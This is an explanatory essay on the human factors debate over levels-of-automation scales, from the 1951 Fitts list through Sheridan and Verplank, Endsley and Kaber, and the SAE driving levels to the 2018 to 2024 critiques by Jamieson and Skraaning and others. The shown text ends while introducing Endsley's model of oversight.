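# The Dispute over Levels of Automation in Human Factors Research, and What It Means for AI Agents

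## What levels of automation are and where the scales came from

Levels of automation are numbered steps on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. At the lowest level, the person does all or nearly all of the work. At the highest, the machine does it without consulting anyone. In between are arrangements such as a computer that proposes an action and waits for approval. The scales belong to human factors, the field that studies how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment. The best-known scale dates from 1978, and researchers have applied such scales to aircraft, air traffic control, power plants and cars. Similar scales now exist for AI agents, AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with some freedom from human direction.

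Almost everyone agrees that automation comes in degrees, but researchers disagree about whether numbering those degrees is useful. Critics hold that the scales misdirect designers and fail to predict how people perform, while defenders, among them the engineer David Kaber, hold that they organise research and help in early design. Both positions concern the older problem of how to divide a job between people and machines, which human factors researchers call function allocation.

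### The Fitts list

According to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), research on function allocation began in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air navigation and traffic control system. One chapter contained eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that people appeared to be better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including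 computation), and doing many different things at once.

Taken literally, the list implies that engineers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. Fitts's group restricted the comparison to "present-day machines", noted that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later, and mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of skills as other factors that might matter. Many engineers overlooked these qualifications. The list acquired the nickname MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

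In air traffic control, Fitts's own field, his list can support giving the same task to either the machine or the person. A controller watches a radar display for aircraft that are going to pass too close to each other. Suppose a program extrapolates every aircraft's track and warns the controller of a coming conflict, but proposes no remedy. The list favours the machine for detecting conflicts because extrapolating tracks is routine computation, but it also favours the person because picking out two converging tracks on a screen means perceiving patterns of light. Choosing which aircraft to turn calls for judgment, so that stays with the controller.

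Critics also pointed out, as de Winter and Dodou recount, that the list has no place for tasks that people and machines both do well, or that neither does well, and that it treats the division of work as fixed when either might take a task depending on the moment. Applying the list precisely would also take a lot of measurement. Jamieson and Skraaning, two of the main critics of levels, recall that Fitts's group saw that a research programme was needed to supply data on human performance, and that Price, reviewing the methods in 1985, still found a "general weakness of applicability". The methods relied on large stocks of data that engineers could calibrate to each new design.

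People used the list anyway. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which de Winter and Dodou cite, found that the list or its variants were the most widely used allocation technique. De Winter and Dodou themselves defend the list only as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made, not as a tool for making new ones.

### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The scale that started the dispute comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Deep water was dangerous for divers, fully independent robots did not exist, and steering an arm by hand over a poor communication link was slow. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer on the device acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions while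 a person monitors it and occasionally steps in.

In one system from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm repeated the cycle. Otherwise, it stopped and returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes this arrangement well, and Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels to cover the range between them.

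Most later readers know the scale from a shorter list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed in 2000, and which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces. The two versions differ more than their common reputation suggests. In paraphrase:

| Level | 1978 table | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person makes all decisions and takes all actions |
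| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
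| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it | The person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The computer tells the person only if asked |
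| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person if it decides to | The computer tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The 1978 table applied to a single elementary decision, and it had two further columns, one for the human's functions and one for the computer's. Both columns used a few verbs (request, get, select, approve, start and tell). The table showed, for example, that at level 5 the computer gets the options and selects an action, the human approves it, and the computer starts it. The 2000 list dropped both columns and kept one line per level, nearly always with the computer as its subject, so readers have to work out what the person does at each step. The complaint that levels describe only the machine therefore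 applies more strongly to the 2000 list than to the table it came from.

The level numbers also differ between versions, so a designer who reports "level 4" has to say which version they mean. At level 1 of the 1978 scale, a computer already carries out the person's decision, while level 1 of the 2000 scale involves no computer help at all. Other versions differ too. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for petroleum engineers, gives an eight-step revision that ends at full autonomy.

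From level 7 upwards in both versions, the computer does all the work, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns about it. So the scale combines who does the work with how much the person knows about it, even though the two can vary separately. For example, a fully automatic system can report everything it does.

### What automation does to the operator

Researchers refined the scale mainly because the division of labour affects the operator as well as the machine's output. Three ideas about the operator recur in almost every study.

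Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to come next. For example, an air traffic controller with situation awareness knows where the aircraft are, understands that two of them are on converging paths, and can tell roughly when they will meet. Experimenters commonly measure it by freezing a simulation and asking the operator questions. Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. One can improve while the other gets worse. A controller who has handed the scanning to a program may feel less burdened but know less about the traffic.

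The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in noticing trouble and taking over when a machine has been doing the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants that run automatically in normal conditions and rely on an operator to step in when something goes wrong. The operator must then diagnose an unusual fault after a long spell of watching. Lack of practice makes this harder, though it affects some skills more than others. Gawron describes a test in a Boeing 747-400 simulator in which 16 airline pilots had kept their instrument scanning and hand-flying skills after years of automated flight, but not cognitive skills such as keeping track of navigation.

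Going back to manual control has its own problems. Gawron cites a 1987 analysis by Wiener that linked heavy workload and fatigue to the manual end of the range, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill to the automatic end. Problems at both ends are a reason to look at the levels in between. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris compared five arrangements: no automation, a system that only advises, one that acts with the person's consent, one that acts unless the person vetoes it, and full automation. In the results that Gawron reproduces, the share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation.

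### Splitting the task into functions and stages

A computer may do one part of a task entirely and another part not at all, which a single scale cannot show. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, dealt with this by dividing control work into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns every function to the human, the computer, or both.

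| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action support | H+C | H | H | H+C |
| 3. Batch processing | H+C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared control | H+C | H+C | H | H+C |
| 5. Decision support | H+C | H+C | H | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | H+C | H+C | H+C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | H+C | C | H | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | H+C | H+C | C | C |
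| 9. Supervisory control | H+C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

Four functions with three possible assignments each give 81 combinations, of which the taxonomy uses ten. The order of the ten levels is partly a matter of judgment. At level 7, the person no longer helps generate options, as at level 6, but regains sole charge of selecting among them, so level 7 is not obviously more automated.

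Endsley and Kaber tested the taxonomy on 30 people, who performed a simulated control task at various levels while the automation occasionally failed. Automating implementation improved performance most, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people who had no part in implementation recovered less well. Performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. One laboratory task with so few participants is modest evidence, but the effects depended on which function the computer had taken over and did not rise or fall steadily with the level number.

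A year later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made the separation more explicit in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They started from a simple account in which a person senses something, interprets it, decides and responds, and matched these steps to four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level, from low to high, so a system is described by four settings instead of one number. The paper's ten-step list describes only the decision stage, which later users often overlooked. A designer may also let the levels change during operation, for example by having the machine take on more when the operator is busy.

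The paper also gave designers a procedure, which starts with choosing which stages to automate and a provisional level for each. Designers first check the likely effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, adjust the levels, and repeat the process until the design no longer needs changes. The first check is only as good as the predictions of how people will perform at a given stage and level, and much of the later dispute is about those predictions.

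Outside the research literature, the most familiar scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published it in 2014 as J3016. At level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene momentarily. At level 1 the system continuously handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 no one needs to take over within the set conditions, and at level 5 the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

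### One warning aid on five scales

The program that warns controllers of conflicts is a fair test because it is useful and ordinary, and it does exactly one thing. The SAE levels apply only to road vehicles, so the last row is based on analogy.

| Scale | Where the aid falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Below level 1 | The computer neither works out options nor carries out a decision |
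| Short list, 2000 | Between levels 1 and 2 | The computer gives some help but offers no options |
| Endsley and Kaber, 1999 | Between levels 1 and 2 | Human and computer share monitoring, the human does everything else, and no level has that pattern |
| Four stages, 2000 | High on analysis, lowest on decision and action | The program predicts conflicts and leaves the response to the controller |
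| SAE levels, by analogy | Level 0 | A system that only warns does none of the driving |

Four of the five scales rate the aid as barely automated. Only the four-stage model shows that the machine has taken over a substantial part of the controller's thinking. A controller who comes to rely on the warnings may stop searching for conflicts, and is then poorly prepared to catch one that the program misses. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can occur here even though the SAE scheme would rate the system at zero.

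Now suppose an improved version lists several manoeuvres and recommends one. This is level 3 in the 1978 table and step 4 in PetroWiki's revision. It fits two levels of the 2000 list, level 3 because it narrows the options and level 4 because it recommends one. It has no exact match in Endsley and Kaber's scale, because the controller still issues the instruction by radio, and every level at which the human and computer both generate options also gives the computer some part in implementation. By analogy with SAE, it remains at level 0 because the program still controls nothing.

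Practitioners have managed with looser classifications. An article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, reported that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were beginning to appear for air traffic controllers. Its larger point was that keeping people "in the loop" is a choice of level rather than a yes-or-no question. A rough scale may be good enough to help engineers and controllers discuss automation in those terms, but it would have to be much better to predict what a controller will do when the aid fails.

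### A short timeline of the dispute

- 1963: Nehemiah Jordan accepts the facts in lists like Fitts's but argues that people and machines complement each other, so that comparing them is a mistake.
- 1983: Bainbridge describes how automation leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not automate.
- 2002: Sidney Dekker and David Woods urge developers to abandon the question of "who does what" and to design machines as team players.
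- 2013: Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, extend the criticism to military autonomy, prompted by a report from the US Defense Science Board.
- March 2018: The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devotes an issue to the subject, which opens with the *Preface to the Special Issue on Advancing Models of Human–Automation Interaction* (2018). According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's lead article returns to Sheridan and Verplank and takes up the conceptual criticisms of levels. Other researchers respond, Jamieson and Skraaning among them.
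- 2019–2020: The argument moves to the journal *Human Factors* and to data. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse, applies in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, dispute that the study tested the claim ("DOA" is degree of automation, a ranking that combines stage and level). Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, stand by their sceptical conclusion.
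- 2024: Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have never settled what counts as a failure, and use three aviation safety events to challenge narrow definitions. Fifteen commentaries follow. One of them, by Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, makes a case for keeping several definitions in use.

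## The case that the scales misdirect designers

Critics of levels of automation make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that a scale leads engineers to ask how much of a job the machine should take over, when the harder question is how the person and the machine will work together afterwards. The second is that the scales amount to a scientific theory of how people perform with automation, and that this theory has failed. Either argument could be right without the other, since a scale could predict workload exactly and still not help a designer with the display, or be built on the right question and still predict badly.

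Some of the critics' objections imply that a scale is false, some that it is incomplete, and some only that people misuse it. Designers should drop a false scale, but they can add to an incomplete one. A misused scale may only need better instructions.

### The substitution argument

The argument about design goes back partly to Bainbridge's work on process plants. Bibby and colleagues had noted the paradox that even a highly automated electric power network needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend it. Bainbridge concluded from this that the operator's contribution may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced.

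In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) used the same reasoning to criticize function allocation itself. They rejected the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. According to the abstract, deciding "who does what" cannot bring progress because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods therefore saw no point in refining the lists and proposed another question, "How do we make them get along together?"

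The conflict-warning program for air traffic controllers shows what they meant. A controller who searches the display for conflicts also learns where all the aircraft are. When the program does the searching, the controller learns less of this and has new tasks, which are to judge whether a warning is genuine, decide whether to act now or wait for the tracks to diverge, and remember which conflicts the program tends to miss. An allocation table would show only that detection had moved from the person to the machine.

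This criticism may apply less to levels of automation than to the Fitts list. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who proposed the leading model of levels, wrote in 2000 that automation does not simply replace human activity but changes it, often in ways the designers did not intend. They asked engineers to estimate the effects of a chosen level on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and to revise the level if the effects look bad. So they did not hold the assumption that Dekker and Woods attacked. In 2008 they complained that their critics had caricatured the framework as "abracadabra" and had made factual and conceptual errors in describing it.

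The 2008 reply also defended the measures the procedure depends on. Dekker and Woods, and later Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, had called situation awareness, workload and trust "folk models" that lacked a strong empirical basis. If they were right, the check on human effects would be of little use, since it consists largely of estimating such things. Parasuraman and colleagues answered that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and ratings. This is a good answer to the charge that the concepts are unscientific, but it does not show that a given level of automation produces a given amount of workload.

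A narrower version of the substitution argument still holds. Designers following the 2000 procedure consider how much workload or awareness will change, but this can miss a change in the work itself. A controller might report the same workload after a warning program is introduced, even though judging alarms has replaced searching. The designer would need to know this, because judging alarms requires different training and different information on the display. A designer using the procedure can still look for such changes, but the levels don't help find them.

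Dekker and Woods also claimed more than their premise supports. Even if automation changes the nature of the work, the changes may follow regular patterns that experimenters can measure. For example, Endsley and Kaber found that people who had no part in implementing actions recovered less well after a failure. How to make a controller and a program "get along" is a good question, but designers still have to ask "who does what", including which of the two will choose the manoeuvre and which will transmit it.

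### What a level leaves undesigned

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed existing ways of making machines more like teammates, including supervisory control, adaptive automation and adjustable autonomy. They argued that all of these relied on levels of autonomy both to benchmark the machine and to decide how to divide tasks. In the 2018 exchange, Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich objected that the scales describe the machine, cover a single moment of action, and do not address how to design the interaction. They wanted designers to study interdependence, the ways in which a person and a machine rely on each other during a shared task.

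The complaint that scales describe the machine fits the short list from 2000 better than Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, which states whether the human, the computer or both perform each function. But when both perform a function, the taxonomy doesn't specify how they share the work. Its code for shared monitoring, H+C, covers a controller and a program that watch the same traffic independently, that split the airspace between them, or that divide the work so the program watches and the controller checks its output. These arrangements would fail in different ways. For example, each may catch what the other misses if they watch independently, but not if they split the airspace.

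Sheridan and Verplank said that their table applied to one elementary decision, so the objection about single moments describes a limit they had set themselves. To resolve a conflict, a controller has to notice the problem, pick a manoeuvre, give the instruction, listen to the pilot repeat it, and watch for any new conflict the turn creates. A designer could assign a separate level to each step, and the 2000 model allows levels to change during operation. But these levels do not show what has to carry over from one step to the next. For example, a controller who had no part in choosing a turn may not know enough about the other traffic to check it.

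Defenders of the scales have no good reply to the objection that a level doesn't specify how the person and the computer interact. At level 5, for example, the computer acts if the person approves, but the designer must still decide what the screen shows, how long the person has to answer, whether they can amend the proposal, and what happens if they don't respond. Two products at level 5 could differ on all of these points, and one could be safe while the other was not. This objection shows that the scale is incomplete, but not that it is false.

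In a cockpit, a system's level of automation can give the wrong idea of who is in control. An emergency alert that recommends an action ranks low on most scales because it only advises, but pilots may have so little time or information that they follow it as they would a command. The reverse happens when a crew keeps overriding a system that ranks high. In both cases the level correctly records who has formal authority to act, but it doesn't measure who determines the outcome.

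Tasks can also affect each other after a designer has divided them. When a pilot flies by hand with the autothrottle on, the pilot controls the elevator and the machine controls the engines. But an aircraft's pitch and speed are physically linked, so when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. Tasks can also compete for the crew's time. An automatic flight system lowers the crew's workload for most of a flight, but when a controller changes the route, the crew must quickly reprogram it while also answering the controller and finding new charts. Assigning the flight system a single level of automation would reveal neither problem.

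The scales also do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, which is one of the standard criticisms Kaber himself lists, according to EE World. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. If the airline or plant still holds that person accountable, they have to watch the computer closely enough to step in, a substantial task that is left out of the level's description.

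### The Defense Science Board's advice

The US Department of Defense heard similar objections from its own advisers. A Defense Science Board task force on unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and spacecraft reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy". Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), calls the levels "counter-productive" and recommends that the department abandon them.

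The task force argued in part that the studies directed attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also objected to assigning a vehicle one level for a whole mission. An unmanned aircraft may follow its waypoints automatically while one person points the camera and another decides whether to change the plan, which puts the aircraft at several levels at once. The four-stage model of 2000 already allowed for some of this by giving each stage its own level.

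The most specific complaint was about planning. According to the Defense Science Board, the military services had turned ideas from the 1970s into development roadmaps, with milestones based on the computer functions each level required. A programme could then meet its milestones by automating one function after another, without anyone establishing that the people and the machine could carry out the mission together. The task force thought this produced brittle designs, which coped poorly with unforeseen conditions and needed extra staff to compensate. It also thought that programmers neglected the displays that operators use to confirm that a system is following the mission's priorities.

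The task force based these findings on a review of programmes and studies. It did not compare programmes that used levels with similar ones that did not, so the link between levels and brittle designs is an informed judgment. Its most striking figure, the 170 people who commonly supported a single patrol of unmanned aircraft, also has another explanation. Planners had expected to keep 20 surveillance patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and the task force itself attributed the staffing to demand that exceeded the designed capacity. The report was also not entirely independent of the academic critics, since it cites work by Woods, who then joined Bradshaw and colleagues in their attack on "autonomous systems".

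The task force was less critical of the original scale than its recommendation suggests. It wrote that Sheridan's taxonomy was meant as a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction at any given time in a mission, but that readers had "incorrectly interpreted" it as a series of levels of increasing difficulty, with each vehicle assigned to one level. The task force was objecting to how the scale had been used, which leaves open whether it would work well in its intended role.

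The task force rejected the single number but still regarded deciding who does what as central to design, so its proposed replacement keeps more of the old approach than Dekker and Woods would accept. The replacement calls for the "explicit allocation of cognitive functions and responsibilities between the human and computer". Designers would examine that allocation by considering who in the chain of command is using the system, which phase of the mission it is in, and what the design gives up for each benefit. More precise optimisation, for example, may leave a system less able to handle surprises.

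### Levels as a failed theory

Jamieson and Skraaning gave the fullest statement of the argument about science in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, part of the 2018 exchange. Both had spent years running experiments in realistic simulators and designing process control systems. They treated levels as a theory that ought to predict how people perform, and argued that researchers should at least consider rejecting it.

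Jamieson and Skraaning began with Price's 1985 claim that the human performance data needed for function allocation did not exist "and they probably never will". They judged that he had been right, and did not expect their field to find the resources to prove him wrong. The amount of testing required supports their view. Testing each of the 81 combinations that Endsley and Kaber's functions allow on a separate group of 30 people would take 2,430 participants for a single task, and the results might not carry over to another task or to operators with different training.

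This is a strong objection to a look-up table that gives expected performance for each level. It is a weaker objection to rough predictions about whether performance will get better or worse, such as that people will recover less well from a failure if the machine had been doing more of the work. A designer could use such a prediction without data on every combination, provided that it held across many kinds of work. The pooled experiments and the later dispute over nuclear control rooms address whether it does.

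Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that more data would help with complex systems. They shared the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and described the behaviour of complex systems as emergent and essentially unpredictable. They preferred to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and extract design principles from the results. But a design principle is useful only if what worked in one plant will probably work in another, and that is also a prediction. If complex systems were truly unpredictable, their method would have the same problem. Their position makes more sense as a claim that predictions should start from close study of a particular kind of work rather than from a general scale.

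### Are the concepts at fault?

Jamieson and Skraaning then tried to explain why prediction had been so poor. They saw no systematic flaw in the experiments' methods. They drew on Jordan, who had argued in 1963 that when a discipline stays stuck despite hard work, the cause is probably "faulty concepts" rather than a shortage of facts. They suspected that levels were such a concept, and mocked the idea that the research was still in its infancy after 65 years.

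The count of 65 years starts with the Fitts list. Sheridan and Verplank published their scale in 1978, 40 years before the exchange, and Endsley and Kiris's experiment dates from 1995. Jordan was writing about comparisons between people and machines, 15 years before the scale existed. His diagnosis may still apply to levels, since they also divide up work, but someone has to show that it does. The Fitts list compares abilities, while a level describes how work is divided, and that division could affect people in predictable ways even if comparing abilities is a mistake.

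The complaint about missing data is also in tension with the complaint about failed predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that few of the pooled experiments used professionals. They accepted that levels might make valid predictions for simple work, but described a "paucity of data" for complex work. Scarce data can justify withholding trust from a theory, especially where safety is at stake, but they do not show that the theory is false. Showing that would require experiments in complex settings that had a fair chance of detecting the predicted effects and did not find them.

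An attempt to apply the concept gives a more direct reason to suspect it. In their 2018 presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning returned to a 1998 nuclear simulator experiment, for which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these classifications against records of what the automatic devices had done. They counted how often controllers, protective systems and programmed sequences were active, added up the durations, and in some versions subtracted the work that operators had done by hand. The resulting indexes disagreed with each other and did not match the experts' judgments. A scenario could receive almost any classification, depending on the formula.

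Jamieson and Skraaning suggested, in what they called a pessimistic interpretation, that level and task may be inseparable in real work and that levels may be an abstraction with no basis in reality. The result shows how hard it is to assign one overall level to a long stretch of plant operation. It is weaker evidence against the original scale, which applied to single decisions. The indexes also measured activity, not authority. A controller that adjusts a valve a thousand times under an operator's instructions is very active but has little authority. A better test would be to have several experts independently classify the same individual decisions and measure how often they agree.

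### Would finer levels help?

As a remedy, Kaber proposed finer-grained levels, on the view that better descriptions would give better predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted this, because researchers could create separate hierarchies for each stage or system function, and let the levels shift with circumstances, but would eventually be describing unique situations one by one. The resulting theory would fit every past case but give little guidance on a new design.

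This is a real danger, and finer levels would also spread the scarce data across more categories. But some refinements have been useful. The four-stage model separates analysis from decision, which shows how much the conflict-warning program has taken over, and Endsley and Kaber's division into functions revealed effects that a single number would have hidden. A finer scale can help when it separates things that affect people differently, but not when it only cuts the same range into more steps.

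Jamieson and Skraaning also rejected the idea that researchers should keep levels until someone offers a replacement. This is sound as a point about science, since a theory's failures do not depend on whether a rival exists. But a designer with a deadline will use something, if only intuition, and so needs to know whether a weak general model is better or worse than none. Jamieson and Skraaning thought it could be worse, and warned that modelling by levels could mislead designers and lead to unsafe systems. They did not think the rival ideas were ready to replace levels, and cautioned that a fixation on teamwork or trust alone would narrow designers' choices just as levels had.

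### Questions without an answer

The last part of their case returns to design. Research on levels, they argued, implies that designers should manage the relationship between people and automation by adjusting the level and then watching performance, situation awareness and workload. Other questions drop out of sight. They had met several while developing ideas for running highly automated nuclear plants:

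- Should operators deal with many automated agents, each responsible for a component or subsystem, or with a single agent that represents them all?
- Should one crew member communicate with the automation, or should the whole crew share that role?
- Should those exchanges be private between one person and the machine, or open for everyone to follow?

They found no useful guidance on these questions in the existing research on levels, because the scales describe "the human" as if there were only one. When two controllers share a sector of airspace, one may talk to the aircraft while the other plans ahead. If the warning program alerts only the planner, the person talking to the pilots may learn of the conflict late. If it alerts both, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The program has the same level on the scales whichever controllers it alerts.

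The claim that the approach "prematurely closes off" such questions goes further. A designer who uses levels can still ask who should receive an alert, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave no evidence that designers who use levels ask this less often than others do. Their argument about research is stronger. If experimenters vary the level and measure the same three outcomes each time, the literature will offer little to a designer with a different question. Kaber's own list of criticisms includes the complaint that levels "don't address the right design 'question'".

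### False, incomplete or misused

The objections call for different evidence, and some of them would stand even if the predictions turned out well.

| Objection | Kind of fault | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels assume that the rest of the work stays the same | Misuse, since the 2000 paper denies it | Whether designers who use levels look for new tasks and changed skills |
| Each vehicle has one level for its whole mission | Misuse, by the Defense Science Board's own account | Whether project plans assign levels to vehicles or to functions |
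| Levels leave displays, timing and crew roles open | Incomplete | Whether designers have other methods that cover these |
| Levels fail to predict performance in complex work | False, if it holds up | Experiments with professionals that could detect the predicted effects |
| Real work cannot be sorted into levels | False, if it holds up | Whether independent experts classify the same decisions alike |

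Misuse of the scale is hard to separate from a fault in the scale itself. A numbered list from 1 to 10 looks like a ladder, and people who plan projects are used to treating higher numbers as progress. If many competent readers make the same mistake, the format is partly to blame. Later versions dropped the 1978 table's column for the human's functions, which made the problem worse.

Defenders can avoid the charge of falsehood by saying that the levels only describe arrangements and were never meant to predict anything. But a purely descriptive scale, though it can still help engineers talk to each other, gives them no reason to choose level 4 over level 6. *To automate or not to automate*, a 2023 article in *Ergonomics*, argued that the taxonomies were largely descriptive and did not explain how or why a task should go to a person or a machine. To recommend a level, a designer needs a prediction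 of what will happen to the operator that is good enough to act on.

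## The case for keeping levels, fully or for a smaller job

In his lead article in the 2018 exchange, Kaber wanted designers to be able to use levels to predict how people will respond to a given division of work, and he accepted that levels did not yet allow this reliably. Several of the researchers who answered him would keep levels only for describing systems, a use that needs less evidence and is not open to the charge of failed predictions.

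### What Kaber conceded

Kaber had helped write the ten-level taxonomy of 1999, so he was partly defending his own work, but he set out the criticisms plainly. Besides the complaints about responsibility and about asking the wrong design question, EE World Online quotes one that "some LOAs [levels of automation] should not be used." Level 9 of the 1978 scale is an obvious candidate, since the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Including such a level does no harm if the scale only describes possible arrangements, but a scale meant to guide designers should mark it as bad.

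Kaber conceded more about the evidence. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he was concerned that individual experiments showed inconsistent trends across levels, and he wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. He also allowed that the account of human information processing behind the four-stage model may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that teamwork and trust might matter as well.

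Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with nearly all of this. They and Kaber even applied the same test, which was whether researchers can connect observed performance to the theoretical account of a level. Kaber wrote that if researchers cannot do this, "such descriptions have little import in terms of systems design". The two sides disagreed about what to do with a theory that had not yet passed the test.

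Kaber's first reason for repairing levels was that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning asked how useful a model with poor predictions could be, and the answer depends on what a designer uses it for. An engineer reading the 1999 taxonomy might notice that a program could share the work of generating options with an air traffic controller instead of taking it over. The engineer gains that idea even if the taxonomy predicts nothing. But a prediction that workload will fall at a certain level helps only if it is correct, and Kaber wanted tables that designers could consult for such predictions.

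His second reason was that practitioners adopt levels, with SAE's scale for cars as the main example. But SAE's stated purpose for its levels, clear communication, was more modest than Kaber's. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, a critique of the car levels, quote the standard's caveat that it "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". SAE's use of levels is good evidence that an industry wanted common terms, but little evidence of whether those terms predict what drivers do. Kaber himself called the standard a social construct.

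Finally, Kaber argued for keeping levels because human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected this reason outright, and many of the commentaries in the exchange weakened it by proposing alternative methods. None of the alternatives had a long record of use, but Kaber soon began to look for places where they would fit.

### Writing the driver into Level 3

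Kaber proposed a remedy he called descriptive levels. The name is confusing, because these levels would involve more prediction than the old ones. Kaber (2019) explained the idea in a talk that looked back on the exchange, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. Each level would state what its allocation of tasks implies for a driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, under both normal and abnormal conditions. That makes six statements per level, or 36 for the six SAE levels.

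For the program that warns controllers of conflicts, an entry might state that controllers detect conflicts sooner and feel slightly less burdened while the program works, but that when it misses a conflict, they find it later than colleagues who have been scanning the display themselves. Engineers could check each part in a simulator. They can't check the original SAE definitions this way, because those specify what the driver is supposed to do, not what the driver is likely to do. Descriptive levels would at least make it easier to discover that a level is wrong.

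Kaber applied the idea to SAE's Level 3, where a person takes over when prompted. EE World Online reports that his version involves the person more, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and the system, and intervening.

This seems to change the level as well as describe it. A driver who watches the road and the system is doing much of what SAE expects at Level 2, where the driver supervises. SAE's Level 3 lets the driver stop supervising until the car asks for help, but under Kaber's definition that driver would be neglecting part of the job. Kaber may well have been right that people need to stay involved to take over safely. But that is a reason to doubt that SAE's Level 3 is workable, rather than to redefine it. If a manufacturer used one definition and a regulator used the other, they would mean different things by the same number.

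The remedy also needs data that critics since Price have said will never exist. Kaber suggested taking the projections from records of earlier systems or from benchmarking, then adding results from the new system once people were using it. This is more practical than testing every possible allocation in a laboratory. A team designing the second version of the warning program could start with years of records from the first.

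Those records would reflect the first version's display, false alarm rate and user training, as well as its level. They could be very useful for designing the second version but of little use for understanding other products at the same level. To learn about the level itself, researchers would have to compare several products that share it and find that people respond to them similarly. If people respond differently to each product, the records describe the individual products, and the level number adds no useful information.

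### Endsley's model of oversight

Endsley, Kaber's co-author in 1999, also defended levels in the exchange, but her *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) had already narrowed their role. In its model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level of automation is one design choice among several. The others include adaptive automation, in which the division of work shifts during operation, and granularity of control, meaning how detailed a person's instructions to the machine have to be.

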